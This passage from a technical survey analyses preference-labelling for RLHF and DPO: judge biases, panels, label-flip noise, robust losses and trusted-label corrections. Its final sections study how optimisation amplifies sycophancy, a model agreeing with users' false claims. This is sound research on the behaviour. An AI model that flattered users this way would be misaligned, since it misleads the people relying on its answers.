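An AI judge's faults are easier to find than those of human labellers. A developer can swap the order of the responses in thousands of pairs, or pad them with extra text, and run the judge again for little money. A similar check on forty labellers would take weeks and still reveal little about each of them.

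### Both orders, rubrics and reasoning

Judging both orders and averaging the results doubles the number of calls. It removes position bias from the label, but if the judge picks the first slot both times, the responses tie at 50% and the label doesn't show which is better. In Zarei and colleagues' worst case, more than half of the pairs would have no preference. Averaging also doesn't correct bias from length or formatting, which are the same in both orders.

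Soumik compared this remedy on the MT-Bench pairs with a rubric of five criteria and with an instruction to reason step by step before giving a verdict. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
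| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Calls per label | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The rubric alone changed little. All three remedies together helped Claude, Gemini Flash and Llama, but made no real difference to Gemini Pro or GPT-4o. The best result came from one of the cheaper models. With all three remedies, 100,000 labels would cost roughly $100 with Gemini 2.5 Flash (about $0.001 each) and $1,500 with Claude Sonnet 4 (about $0.015 each).

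The gains from judging both orders depend partly on how the test treats ties. People called a tie on 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, so a method that produces more ties can sometimes match them. On LLMBar, where one response is clearly better and the other only looks attractive, judging both orders lowered every judge's score by between 1.5 and 11.1 points, because each disagreement between the two orders became a tie and a tie was always wrong. Ties matter less for training data, because a developer can drop the tied pairs and lose only some data.

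A change that reduces one bias can make another worse. Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict reduced Claude's formatting score from 0.68 to 0.49 but raised GPT-4o's preference for padding from −0.04 to +0.26. A developer who changes the judge's prompt therefore has to test for every bias again.

Letting the judge declare a tie helps when responses are close. Zarei and colleagues combined this option with a prompt that made the judge reflect on each criterion separately. Together, the two changes reduced disagreement between verdicts from different response orders by 44% to 65% for every judge and layout.

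### Panels of judges

A panel takes the majority verdict or average score of several different models. Soumik cites a 2024 study in which diverse panels were more reliable than single judges, and a 2025 study in which several judges working together amplified some biases. Asking one model three times triples the cost but reduces only that model's random variation.

A panel of judges helps less when its members make the same mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 25% of pairs and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 16%. If all three instead fail on the same 20% of pairs, and only their remaining errors (5% of pairs for each judge) are independent, the majority is wrong on about 21%. Adding more judges that fail on those same pairs cannot bring the error rate below 20%.

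Different AI judges often seem to make the same mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues found that the same prompts misled typed decision models and ordinary language-model judges. Soumik's results suggest that judges also share a formatting bias, since a panel of Claude and the two Gemini models would still strongly favour markdown. For length, a panel could combine judges that favour longer answers with judges that favour shorter ones, but a developer would have to measure each judge's bias first.

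### Training a judge to ignore a bias

Zhou and colleagues trained judges on pairs in which the worse response had been altered to include an appealing but irrelevant feature, such as extra length or confident wording. Before training, the alterations in JudgeBiasBench reversed 26.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct verdicts. Training on ordinary pairs reduced this to 20.7%. Adding altered pairs to the ordinary ones reduced it to 10.8%, but also lowered accuracy on two general tests of judges, from 53.4% to 49.7% on JudgeBench and from 61.8% to 59.3% on RM-Bench. Using more altered pairs lowered some general scores further without making the judge more robust.

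The judge may have learned the opposite bias. After training, it was right on 77.4% of the altered pairs but only 72.1% of the original ones, although the alterations were meant to make the task harder. For biases of style, both the training data and the benchmark gave the appealing feature, such as length or confidence, to the worse response, so a judge could do well by treating that feature as a sign of a bad answer. Adding the same features to better responses, as Lukassen and colleagues did with padding, would show whether this happened.

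Gains in agreement with people may also have other causes. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge in three stages, one of which used pairs altered in order, length and formatting. Agreement with human labels on the PandaLM test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the altered-pair stage, agreement reached 75.7%, so that stage added about 1 point.

Feuer and colleagues adjust the judge's scores rather than changing the judge. They measure how far the scores move when, for example, only the formatting changes, then shrink the scores towards the middle and add random noise. This puts a mathematical limit on how much such a change is likely to move the final scores. The adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The method suits leaderboards better than preference labels, because the noise does not remove a consistent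 preference for markdown and shrinking the scores weakens real preferences along with false ones.

### Correcting a judge with trusted human labels

A developer can use a small set of reliable human labels to find how a judge differs from people, then adjust the judge's other labels. For example, the human labels might show no preference between certain long and short answers, while the judge picks the long one 60% of the time, at odds of 1.5 to 1. If the judge later gives a long answer a 75% chance of being better, or odds of 3 to 1, the developer can divide those odds by 1.5 to get corrected odds of 2 to 1, or 67%.

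Human labels are expensive, so it matters which pairs people label. Earlier work on active preference learning selects the pairs expected to improve the reward model most. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a label is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a given response is chosen. An evenly matched pair gives 0.25 and a 95–5 pair gives 0.0475, so the close pair provides about five times as much information if the responses differ equally in other ways. Other studies use human labels to correct the judge's estimates and decide where more labels are needed. The savings are limited, at least in model evaluation. Feuer and colleagues cite a result that if a judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates, correction can at best halve the number of trusted labels required.

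A correction can also fail when the mix of pairs changes. Suppose a judge overrates long answers about code and underrates long answers in casual conversation. The two errors cancel on a balanced sample, so the judge appears unbiased. If a developer then selects mostly coding pairs because they seem informative, the judge will favour long answers overall.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, take the judge's bias into account when they choose which pairs it should label. They model people and the judge together:

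$$P_{\text{people}} = \sigma(X^\top\theta), \qquad P_{\text{judge}} = \sigma(X^\top\theta + W^\top a)$$

Here *X* describes how the two responses differ, and θ is how much people care about each difference. *W* describes the differences that may bias the judge, such as length, and *a* is the strength of those biases. The trusted human labels depend only on θ, while the judge's labels depend on both θ and *a*, so fitting the two sets of labels together can separate θ from *a*.

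The separation works only if the pairs allow it. The information that remains about people's preferences is

$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^\top$$

where *A* is the apparent information about θ, *D* is the information about the judge's bias and *C* measures how far the two overlap. Suppose the judge labels 100 fairly even pairs, each with one clearer answer, and its only possible bias is towards length. *A* is then about 25. If the clearer answer is the longer one in half of the pairs, *C* is zero and all 25 units remain. If it is longer in 90 pairs, *C* is 20 and only 9 units remain. If it is longer in every pair, nothing remains, because the judge's labels cannot show whether it is rewarding clarity or length.

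The method picks the set of pairs that leaves the most useful information after this subtraction. It gives more weight to reward errors that would change the policy's behaviour and ignores those that would not.

Du and colleagues tested their method on human votes from Chatbot Arena with 17 judges and 15 label budgets. Compared with a design that chose pairs by *A* alone but used the same final fit, their method reduced the estimated loss in policy quality by 29.1% on average and better predicted people's choices on new pairs. That loss is a proxy calculated from the learned reward, so the result does not show how much better a trained language model's responses would be.

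The method also requires a good description of how the judge differs from people, which developers must learn from earlier pairs that both have labelled. Du and colleagues show that errors in this description can cancel or even reverse the method's advantage. The method cannot correct a bias that the description leaves out, such as a preference for cheerful wording.

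## Random label errors and the losses that correct for them

A careless click can turn a preference label round, so that the worse response counts as the chosen one. Suppose these flips happen at random, at a noise rate of ε. If people prefer a response with probability *p*, it wins this share of the recorded labels:

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With 20% flips, an 80% preference appears as 68%. Of every 100 labels, 64 are unflipped votes for the favourite and 4 are flipped votes for its rival. The favourite's lead in reward falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but it stays ahead, because the formula can also be written as

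$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

and the right-hand side keeps its sign as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove that the best DPO policy shifts by exactly this amount.

With unlimited labels, random flips would therefore make preferences look weaker without changing their order. The policy's behaviour might barely change. With beta at 0.1, the ideal policy's odds in the example fall from about a million to one to about 1,900 to one, so it still gives the better response more than 99.9% of the time.

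However, the shrinkage is uneven, so rescaling all the rewards by one number can't undo it. With 20% of labels flipped, a 60% preference loses about 40% of its lead in reward, while a 99% preference loses about 70%. No lead can exceed 1.39, even if everyone agrees.

Random label flips do more harm in real datasets because the number of labels is limited. If each label is flipped with probability ε, then to tell which of two closely matched responses people prefer, a developer needs about 1/(1−2ε)² times as many labels as without flips.

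| Share of labels flipped | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

A large model can also memorise wrong labels instead of averaging them out, especially when each pair has only one label.

### How quickly DPO gets worse

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) made the standard measurements in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model with DPO to write summaries and dialogue. An 11-billion-parameter reward model defined which response was better, so they could set the noise rate exactly.

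Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the SFT model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45%, the DPO policy beat the SFT model more than half the time. At 50%, the labels carry no information, and training made the model slightly worse. The table above suggests why the win rate falls faster as noise increases. Going from 10% to 20% flipped labels is like reducing the dataset from 64% of its size to 36%, whereas going from 40% to 50% is like removing all the data that was left.

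Later papers often quote only the larger figure, which is also the only one in the study's abstract. Liang and colleagues and Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, write that 10% more noise may lower the win rate by 30%. *RE-PO*, by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), describes drops of "tens of percentage points". These statements are true only when noise is high enough to make labels nearly random. Liang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues put the noise in real datasets at 20% to 40%, which is mostly below that range.

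Newer experiments with larger models fit the gentler part of the curve. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, flipping up to 30% of the labels. They used a reward model to pick the winner between each policy and one trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. After two passes over the data, DPO's win rate fell from 50.0% with no labels flipped to 34.5% with 30% flipped, or about five points for every 10% of labels flipped. In Liang and colleagues' experiments with Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B on three datasets, flipping 20% of the labels lowered DPO's performance by between 1.5 and 14.4 points.

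These figures probably understate the effect of noise, because the original labels already contained errors. If 25% of labels are wrong and a researcher flips a random 20%, some flips correct existing errors, so the noise rate rises only to 35%. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using the reward model to define the correct labels.

The evidence on memorisation is mixed. With 20% of the labels flipped in a dataset of Reddit summaries, Liang and colleagues' Mistral policy won 56.8% of comparisons after one pass over the data and 48.6% after three. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, a second pass helped at every flip rate, though it added 12 points with no labels flipped and 8 with 30% flipped. Luo and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which may have limited how much it could memorise.

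Gao and colleagues also tried simple remedies. A stronger KL penalty (a larger beta) didn't help, which makes sense because it limits the influence of right and wrong labels alike. More dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made the results worse. Keeping only pairs with a clear gap in reward helped when the errors fell mainly on close pairs, even though the best setting discarded more than half of the data. The filter didn't help against random flips, which are just as common among clear pairs. It also required access to the reward model that defined the right answers, and no developer has such a model.

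### Flips that depend on the pair

Flipping 10% of the labels does much more harm if the flips are concentrated in particular kinds of pair than if they are spread at random. Xu and colleagues scored each pair with a formula based on features such as response length, then flipped the label of every pair that scored above a threshold. All the labels in that group were wrong, so no amount of data from it would have recovered the true order.

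The damage was severe on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with a large gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO beat the SFT model 87.0% of the time with no labels flipped, but only 34.1% of the time with 10% of labels flipped. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was 67.0% with no flips and 64.4% with 40% flipped, although the policy's implicit reward then ranked new pairs little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found that three types of noise did similar harm at the same noise rate, but none of those types made most labels wrong for any kind of pair.

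Errors from a weak supervisor are also unlikely to be random. In Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, small language models wrote the SFT examples for larger ones and then chose between the larger models' responses. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. Several rounds of DPO gave little or no improvement over SFT, and sometimes lowered performance.

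The small model's labels were a large part of the problem. On the mathematics task, DPO improved the same SFT model when the labels came from a program that had the correct answers. With the small model's labels, DPO needed a large beta to avoid making the model worse, but a large beta also kept the policy from unlearning the mistakes in its SFT examples. Ye and colleagues got better results by using the labels to repair the SFT data. When the small model chose the larger model's answer over the original example, they replaced the example with that answer, then trained a fresh model on the improved examples.

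DPO still improved on SFT when Ye and colleagues gave workers only 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. The improvement was slow with a large beta, and fast with a small one until it plateaued. Comparing the responses seems to have stayed fairly easy under time pressure. Ye and colleagues did not test PPO, so their results do not show that a reward model would have done better.

### Flips in the reward model's data

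A reward model can average out isolated label errors, but flipped labels can still make it less accurate. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets with different shares of flipped labels. The table shows how often each model ranked the responses in RewardBench correctly.

| Training data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
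|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hh-rlhf | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-Reward | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

Skywork-Reward is a carefully filtered dataset, so flipping some of its labels could do the most harm. The labels in hh-rlhf were already noisy, and adding flips changed little.

A small drop in reward model accuracy can still lead to a much worse policy. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on unmodified hh-rlhf and another after flipping 30% of the labels, then ran PPO with each. The resulting policies had win rates of 74.3% with the original labels and 48.7% with the flipped ones. They don't name the opponent for this test, so 48.7% does not necessarily mean that PPO made the model worse. However, scores from a larger reward model, used as a proxy for human judgement, did fall late in training with the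 flipped labels.

The flipped labels also led the policy further from the reference policy, probably because the reward model had learned some of the wrong labels during its two passes over the data and PPO then exploited its mistakes. Without this effect, the policy should have stayed closer to the reference, because flips shrink the gaps between rewards and so make the KL penalty relatively stronger.

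None of these experiments trains both methods on the same flipped labels and compares the resulting policies. Zhang and colleagues come closest, since they also ran DPO on hh-rlhf. With 20% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate against the SFT examples fell only from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness. But the PPO test used 30% flips and a different evaluator, so the two sets of results are not evidence that either method tolerates flips better.

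As with clean labels, theory predicts that RLHF and DPO will perform equally well on randomly flipped labels if labels are unlimited and both models can represent the preferences, because the flips shrink the reward gap and DPO's margin equally. Xu and colleagues prove that, for both methods, a loss that includes the correct flip probability for each pair has the same minimum on flipped labels as the ordinary loss has on clean ones. A correction designed for DPO can therefore be used for a reward model, and vice versa.

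The theorem assumes that the flip probabilities are known. A second theorem shows how to learn them, but assumes that the model already predicts people's preferences correctly. In practice neither the flip probabilities nor people's true preferences are known, so training has to alternate between estimating the two.

### Correcting for one known flip rate

The simplest corrections use a single noise rate for the whole dataset. Let *m* be the margin in favour of the recorded label, and write the ordinary loss as ℓ(*m*) = −log σ(*m*). Conservative DPO (cDPO) applies label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain:

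$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the second term instead of adding it, and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, this equals the ordinary loss on clean labels, so statisticians call it unbiased. A third option is to use the exact probability of seeing the recorded label, given that it may have flipped:

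$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{exact}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time amounts to this loss with ε at 5%.

The table compares the losses for a noise rate of 20%. The middle columns give the weight with which one label pushes the model towards the response marked as chosen. The last column gives the margin each loss would settle on with many labels, if the true preference is 80% and 20% of the labels have flipped. The correct margin is 1.39.

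| Loss | Weight if the model agrees with the label by 3 | Weight at a margin of zero | Weight if the model contradicts the label by 3 | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| cDPO | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| rDPO | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1.29 | 1.39 |
| Exact probability | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 1.39 |

Conservative DPO limits memorisation because a single label can't push the margin beyond 1.39. It doesn't undo the flips, which have already weakened the preference, and its smoothing weakens the preference further.

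Robust DPO recovers the right margin only on average. It makes stronger updates than DPO on every label, including the wrong ones, and relies on opposing updates cancelling out. If a pair has only one label, there is no opposing update, and the loss falls without limit as the margin grows. Dividing by 1−2ε, where ε is the noise rate, also magnifies chance variation in the data, by a factor of five at 40% noise and by more as the rate approaches 50%.

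The exact loss also recovers the margin, and under it a label has little effect on training when the model scores the other response much higher. This reduces the harm from wrong labels, but it also means that correct labels do little to fix the model's largest ranking errors.

Luo and colleagues gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate and compared them with DPO. A win rate of 50% again means that a method performs as well as DPO trained on unflipped labels.

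| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |

The order matches what the margins in the previous table suggest, but results elsewhere vary. With Xu and colleagues' pair-dependent flips on HH_Golden, cDPO did much better than DPO. At a 10% flip rate, it won 57.0% of comparisons, while DPO won 34.1%. A limit on the margin may help more there, because without one DPO could learn a whole group of wrong labels very firmly.

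The same losses can train reward models. Zhang and colleagues found that when 20% of the labels were flipped, smoothing and the unbiased loss each raised average accuracy across their tests from 67.8% to roughly 70%, but neither helped when 40% were flipped.

### Estimating flip rates by pair or by labeller

Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), from Xu and colleagues, uses the exact loss with a separate flip probability for each pair. A logistic regression estimates that probability from the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the model and the gap between their implicit rewards. Training alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy. A pair has no effect on the policy if its estimated flip probability is 50%, and pushes the policy towards the response marked as rejected if the estimate is higher.

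On HH_Golden, FA-DPO kept its win rate against the SFT model between 78.6% and 88.9% at flip rates from 10% to 40%, while DPO never exceeded 34.1%. With Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and 40% flips, FA-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons and DPO won 56.1%. However, the test suited FA-DPO because the researchers created the flips with a logistic formula on the same kinds of feature, although they let FA-DPO see only the lengths. Real labellers' mistakes may not follow such a formula. Without added flips, FA-DPO won 66.9% of comparisons on UltraFeedback and DPO won 67.0%.

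RE-PO estimates reliability by labeller. Each labeller *k* has a reliability η, the share of their labels that are correct. If the policy gives the recorded label a probability *p*, the chance that the label is correct is

$$w = \frac{\eta\,p}{\eta\,p + (1-\eta)(1-p)}$$

The policy then trains on *w* as a soft label, and the labeller's reliability is reset to the average *w* over all their labels. Suppose a labeller is right 80% of the time and the policy contradicts one of their labels by a margin of 3. Then *p* is about 0.05 and *w* is about 0.17, so the label is probably wrong.

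The push towards the recorded label is proportional to *w* − *p*, which is 0.12 in this example. It is the same weight as in the table for the exact loss. Because RE-PO recalculates *w* at every step, the push stays positive whenever the labeller's reliability is above 50%. RE-PO therefore weakens suspicious labels from a generally reliable person but does not reverse them, so Cao and colleagues' statement that a low *w* reverses the direction of training isn't quite right. When applied to DPO, RE-PO makes the same correction as FA-DPO for a given flip probability, but the two methods estimate that probability differently.

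The evidence for the method is strongest where the labellers' identities are known. On MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 people, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral 7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3 8B. Cao and colleagues also flipped labels in copies of UltraFeedback and found that the estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones.

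RE-PO's largest gain is less certain. On an UltraFeedback-based dataset without labeller identities, where RE-PO can estimate only one overall reliability, it raised Mistral's win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% with a starting reliability of 0.9. With starting values of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the win rate was about 31%, so more than half of the gain depended on starting at 0.9. Label smoothing reached 29.7% and rDPO reached 28.1%.

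### Discounting labels that the model contradicts

A partly trained model can also help find wrong labels, because it has learned from thousands of other pairs. But if it has already learned a mistake, its predictions will count against the correct labels that could have fixed that mistake.

Liang and colleagues' ROPO adds a second term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\big[\ell(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

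The added term cannot exceed α, however strongly the model contradicts the label. With α at 14, the value they used, a label's weight is 1.00 at a margin of zero and falls to 0.39 when the model contradicts the label by a margin of 3. They prove that randomly flipping fewer than 50% of labels doesn't change the optimum of the added term. This works because the term ignores the strength of a preference, so a 51% majority and a 99% majority both lead to certainty. They keep the DPO term partly to soften that effect on people with minority preferences.

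ROPO also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and replaces some of them with new pairs, in which an original response counts as better than one the policy has just written. On Reddit summaries with Mistral, ROPO won 79.0% of comparisons with no added flips and 75.8% with 40% of labels flipped, while DPO's win rate fell from 63.0% to 49.6%. ROPO's 16-point lead with no added flips could be due to errors in the original labels or to the new pairs. When Liang and colleagues tested ROPO's loss alone on UltraFeedback, it did worse than DPO with no added flips (89.2% against 90.6%) and better with 40% of labels flipped (86.3% against 82.7%).

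Zhang and colleagues train two reward models so that neither selects its own training pairs. In every batch, each model selects the 70% to 80% of pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on that selection. With 40% of the labels in hh-rlhf flipped, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 64.4% to 74.4%. A single model that selected its own training pairs reached 67.6%. The method also works for DPO, with two policies in place of the reward models.

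RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, gives every pair its own reliability *w* and learns it together with the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RW}} = -\log\big[w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)\big] + P(w)$$

The first part is the exact loss again, with 1 − *w* as the pair's flip probability. Without the penalty *P*, the best fit would reverse every label that the policy contradicts. The penalty is zero when *w* is 1 and grows as *w* falls, so a label keeps its full weight unless the policy contradicts it by more than a threshold. In the language-model experiments, this threshold was 0.85 standard deviations of the policy's margins. A label contradicted by two standard deviations had a reliability *w* of about 0.64, and no label could fall below 0.54. A label has no effect when *w* is 0.5, so these settings discount suspicious labels but never reverse them.

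After two passes, RW-DPO's win rate against DPO on unflipped labels was 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% when 10%, 20% and 30% of labels were flipped. PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, which partly reverses labels according to the policy's margin, scored 53.7%, 54.2% and 54.0%. Neither win rate fell much as flips increased. After one pass, both still fell steeply, RW-DPO's from 46.2% to 31.6%, because the policy's margins were not yet informative.

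The two methods may owe little of their success to identifying incorrect labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO did equally well, although its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than expected by chance. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added. They may be correcting errors in the original UltraFeedback labels, or they may help by weakening the training signal from any label that conflicts with the policy's ranking, whether or not the label is correct. One reward model judged all these comparisons, so the results could also depend partly on its biases.

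### What a single label can reveal

Even a perfect model could not identify most flipped labels from one label per pair. Suppose the model correctly estimates that 80% of people prefer response A and that 20% of labels flip at random. Then 16% of labels favour B because the labeller preferred A and the label flipped (0.8 × 0.2), and another 16% favour B because the labeller preferred B and the label did not flip (0.2 × 0.8). A label favouring B is therefore as likely to be a mistake as a real minority preference.

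| People who prefer A | Labels that favour B, with 20% flips | Share of those labels that are flips |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44% | 27% |
| 80% | 32% | 50% |
| 95% | 23% | 83% |
| 99% | 21% | 96% |

Reversing every label that contradicts a 60% preference would be wrong nearly three times out of four and would discard the preferences of people who want something different, whereas reversing labels that contradict a 99% preference would nearly always be right.

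Luo and colleagues state the limit formally. If a label is equally likely to be flipped or correct, and the true difference in reward between the two responses is *d*, no method can have an error rate below

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

when it decides which is the case. For an 80% preference that is 20%, and for a 60% preference it is 40%. To identify every flip in a dataset of *n* labels, the reward differences have to be at least roughly the logarithm of *n*. With 20,000 labels that is about 9.9, which means that people would have to choose the better response 20,000 times for each time they chose the other. Few pairs outside arithmetic are so clear. The limit applies equally to a reward model and to DPO, since it concerns the labels and not the training method.

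Simulations with known preferences show the same dependence. When Luo and colleagues flipped only clear-cut pairs, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips, and 91% of its flags were correct. When the flips included less clear pairs, it flagged 70% of them. On the language model, at most half of its flags were correct.

A method that can't identify individual flipped labels may still estimate overall preferences well. In the same simulations, with labels flipped at random, RW-DPO's average error in estimating preferences was 0.381, compared with 0.632 for ordinary DPO. The exact loss with a single flip rate, which doesn't identify individual flips, had an average error of 0.385.

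### Using a few trusted labels

Collecting more labels of the same quality for a pair cannot show how often its labels are flipped, because a 68–32 split could come from an 80% preference with 20% of labels flipped or from a 68% preference with none flipped. Careful labels on a small sample can distinguish these cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the dataset to estimate its noise rate.

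The estimate has to allow for honest disagreement. On pairs with an 80% preference and 20% flips, a careful label contradicts the dataset's label 39% of the time, nearly twice the flip rate. A second careful label on each pair solves this. If two careful labels agree at a rate *a*₀ and a careful label agrees with the dataset at a rate *a*₁, then for random flips

$$\varepsilon = \frac{a_0 - a_1}{2a_0 - 1}$$

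In the example, *a*₀ is 0.68 and *a*₁ is 0.608, which gives the correct 20%. With 1,000 such pairs, the estimate could still be off by about 10 percentage points either way. If 95% of people preferred the same response in each pair, the margin would be about 4 points, so clear pairs work better here.

Trusted labels can also anchor the reward model directly, much as Du and colleagues use them to correct a judge. The reward model trains on the trusted labels with the ordinary loss and on the rest with the exact loss:

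$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{trusted}} \log \sigma(m_i) \;-\; \sum_{\text{others}} \log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m_i) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m_i)\big]$$

Here *m* is the difference between the two rewards. The trusted labels help set the scale of the rewards, while the much larger set of ordinary labels still helps determine their order. DPO can use the same loss with its implicit rewards.

How many trusted labels to buy depends on the noise rate. For closely matched responses, one careful label carries as much information as 2.8 ordinary labels when 20% of the ordinary labels are flipped, and as much as 25 when 40% are. At the 20% rate, an expert who costs ten times as much as a crowd worker is poor value for bulk labelling, but paying for a small expert sample to measure the noise rate may still be worthwhile.

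## How training enlarges a shared bias in the labels

Random errors in the labels weaken a preference without reversing it, but a bias that labellers share can put the wrong response ahead. Training can then turn a slight leaning among labellers into something the policy does most of the time.

Suppose that a user makes a false claim, and that 55% of the time labellers prefer a response that agrees with it to one that corrects it. The reference policy agrees 30% of the time, and nothing else about the responses affects their reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward for agreeing is higher by ln(55/45), or 0.20. With beta at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.43 to 3.2, so the policy agrees 76% of the time. With beta at 0.05, it agrees 96% of the time.

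| Beta | Agreement if labellers favour it 52 times in 100 | 55 times in 100 | 60 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 34% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 49% | 76% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 68% | 96% | 99.9% |

More labels would only make the estimate of the 0.20 lead more precise. Random flips would reduce the harm. If 20% of the labels were flipped at random, agreement would win 53 times in 100 instead of 55, and with beta at 0.1 the policy would agree 59% of the time.

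DPO has the same effect, even without a separate reward model. With enough labels, it fits a margin of 0.20 between the two implicit rewards, and its ideal policy also agrees 76% of the time. In practice, training with either method usually stops before it reaches the ideal policy, so these figures describe the limit that training moves towards rather than a forecast of its result.

### The covariance rule

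The general term for this habit is sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's view even when facts or sound judgement count against it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a rule for when optimisation increases it. Their beta measures the strength of optimisation, so it is the inverse of the penalty weight. With the penalty weight in its place, the change in any behaviour *g* on a prompt is

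$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

The covariance is positive if the behaviour is more common among the reference policy's high-reward responses. In the example, *g* is 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, and with beta at 0.1 the exponentiated reward is 7.4 for agreement and 1 for correction. Dividing the covariance of 1.35 by the denominator of 2.93 gives a change of 0.46, so agreement rises from 30% to 76%.

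If the reference policy nearly always does the same thing, *g* hardly varies, so mild optimisation causes only a small change. Stronger optimisation, meaning a lower beta, can cause a much larger one. A reference policy that agrees 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time with beta at 0.1, and 36% with beta at 0.05. Shapira and colleagues' conclusion that a starting model confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from the effect therefore holds only for mild optimisation.

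Exponentiation also gives great weight to rare responses with very high rewards. Suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.03. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, the ideal policy agrees 49% of the time with beta at 1 but almost never with beta at 0.1, because the few corrections with a reward of 3 then receive nearly all the weight. A few very highly rated flattering responses can likewise shift the policy towards flattery. Comparing average rewards therefore predicts the direction of change reliably only when optimisation is weak.

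### What labellers have to prefer

For weak optimisation, Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's leaning back to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing response *y*₁ and a correcting response *y*₀ can create a reward gap between the two kinds. Their measure of bias is the average log-odds on those pairs:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right]$$

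If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreement has the higher average reward exactly when *B* is positive. In the running example, *B* is 0.20.

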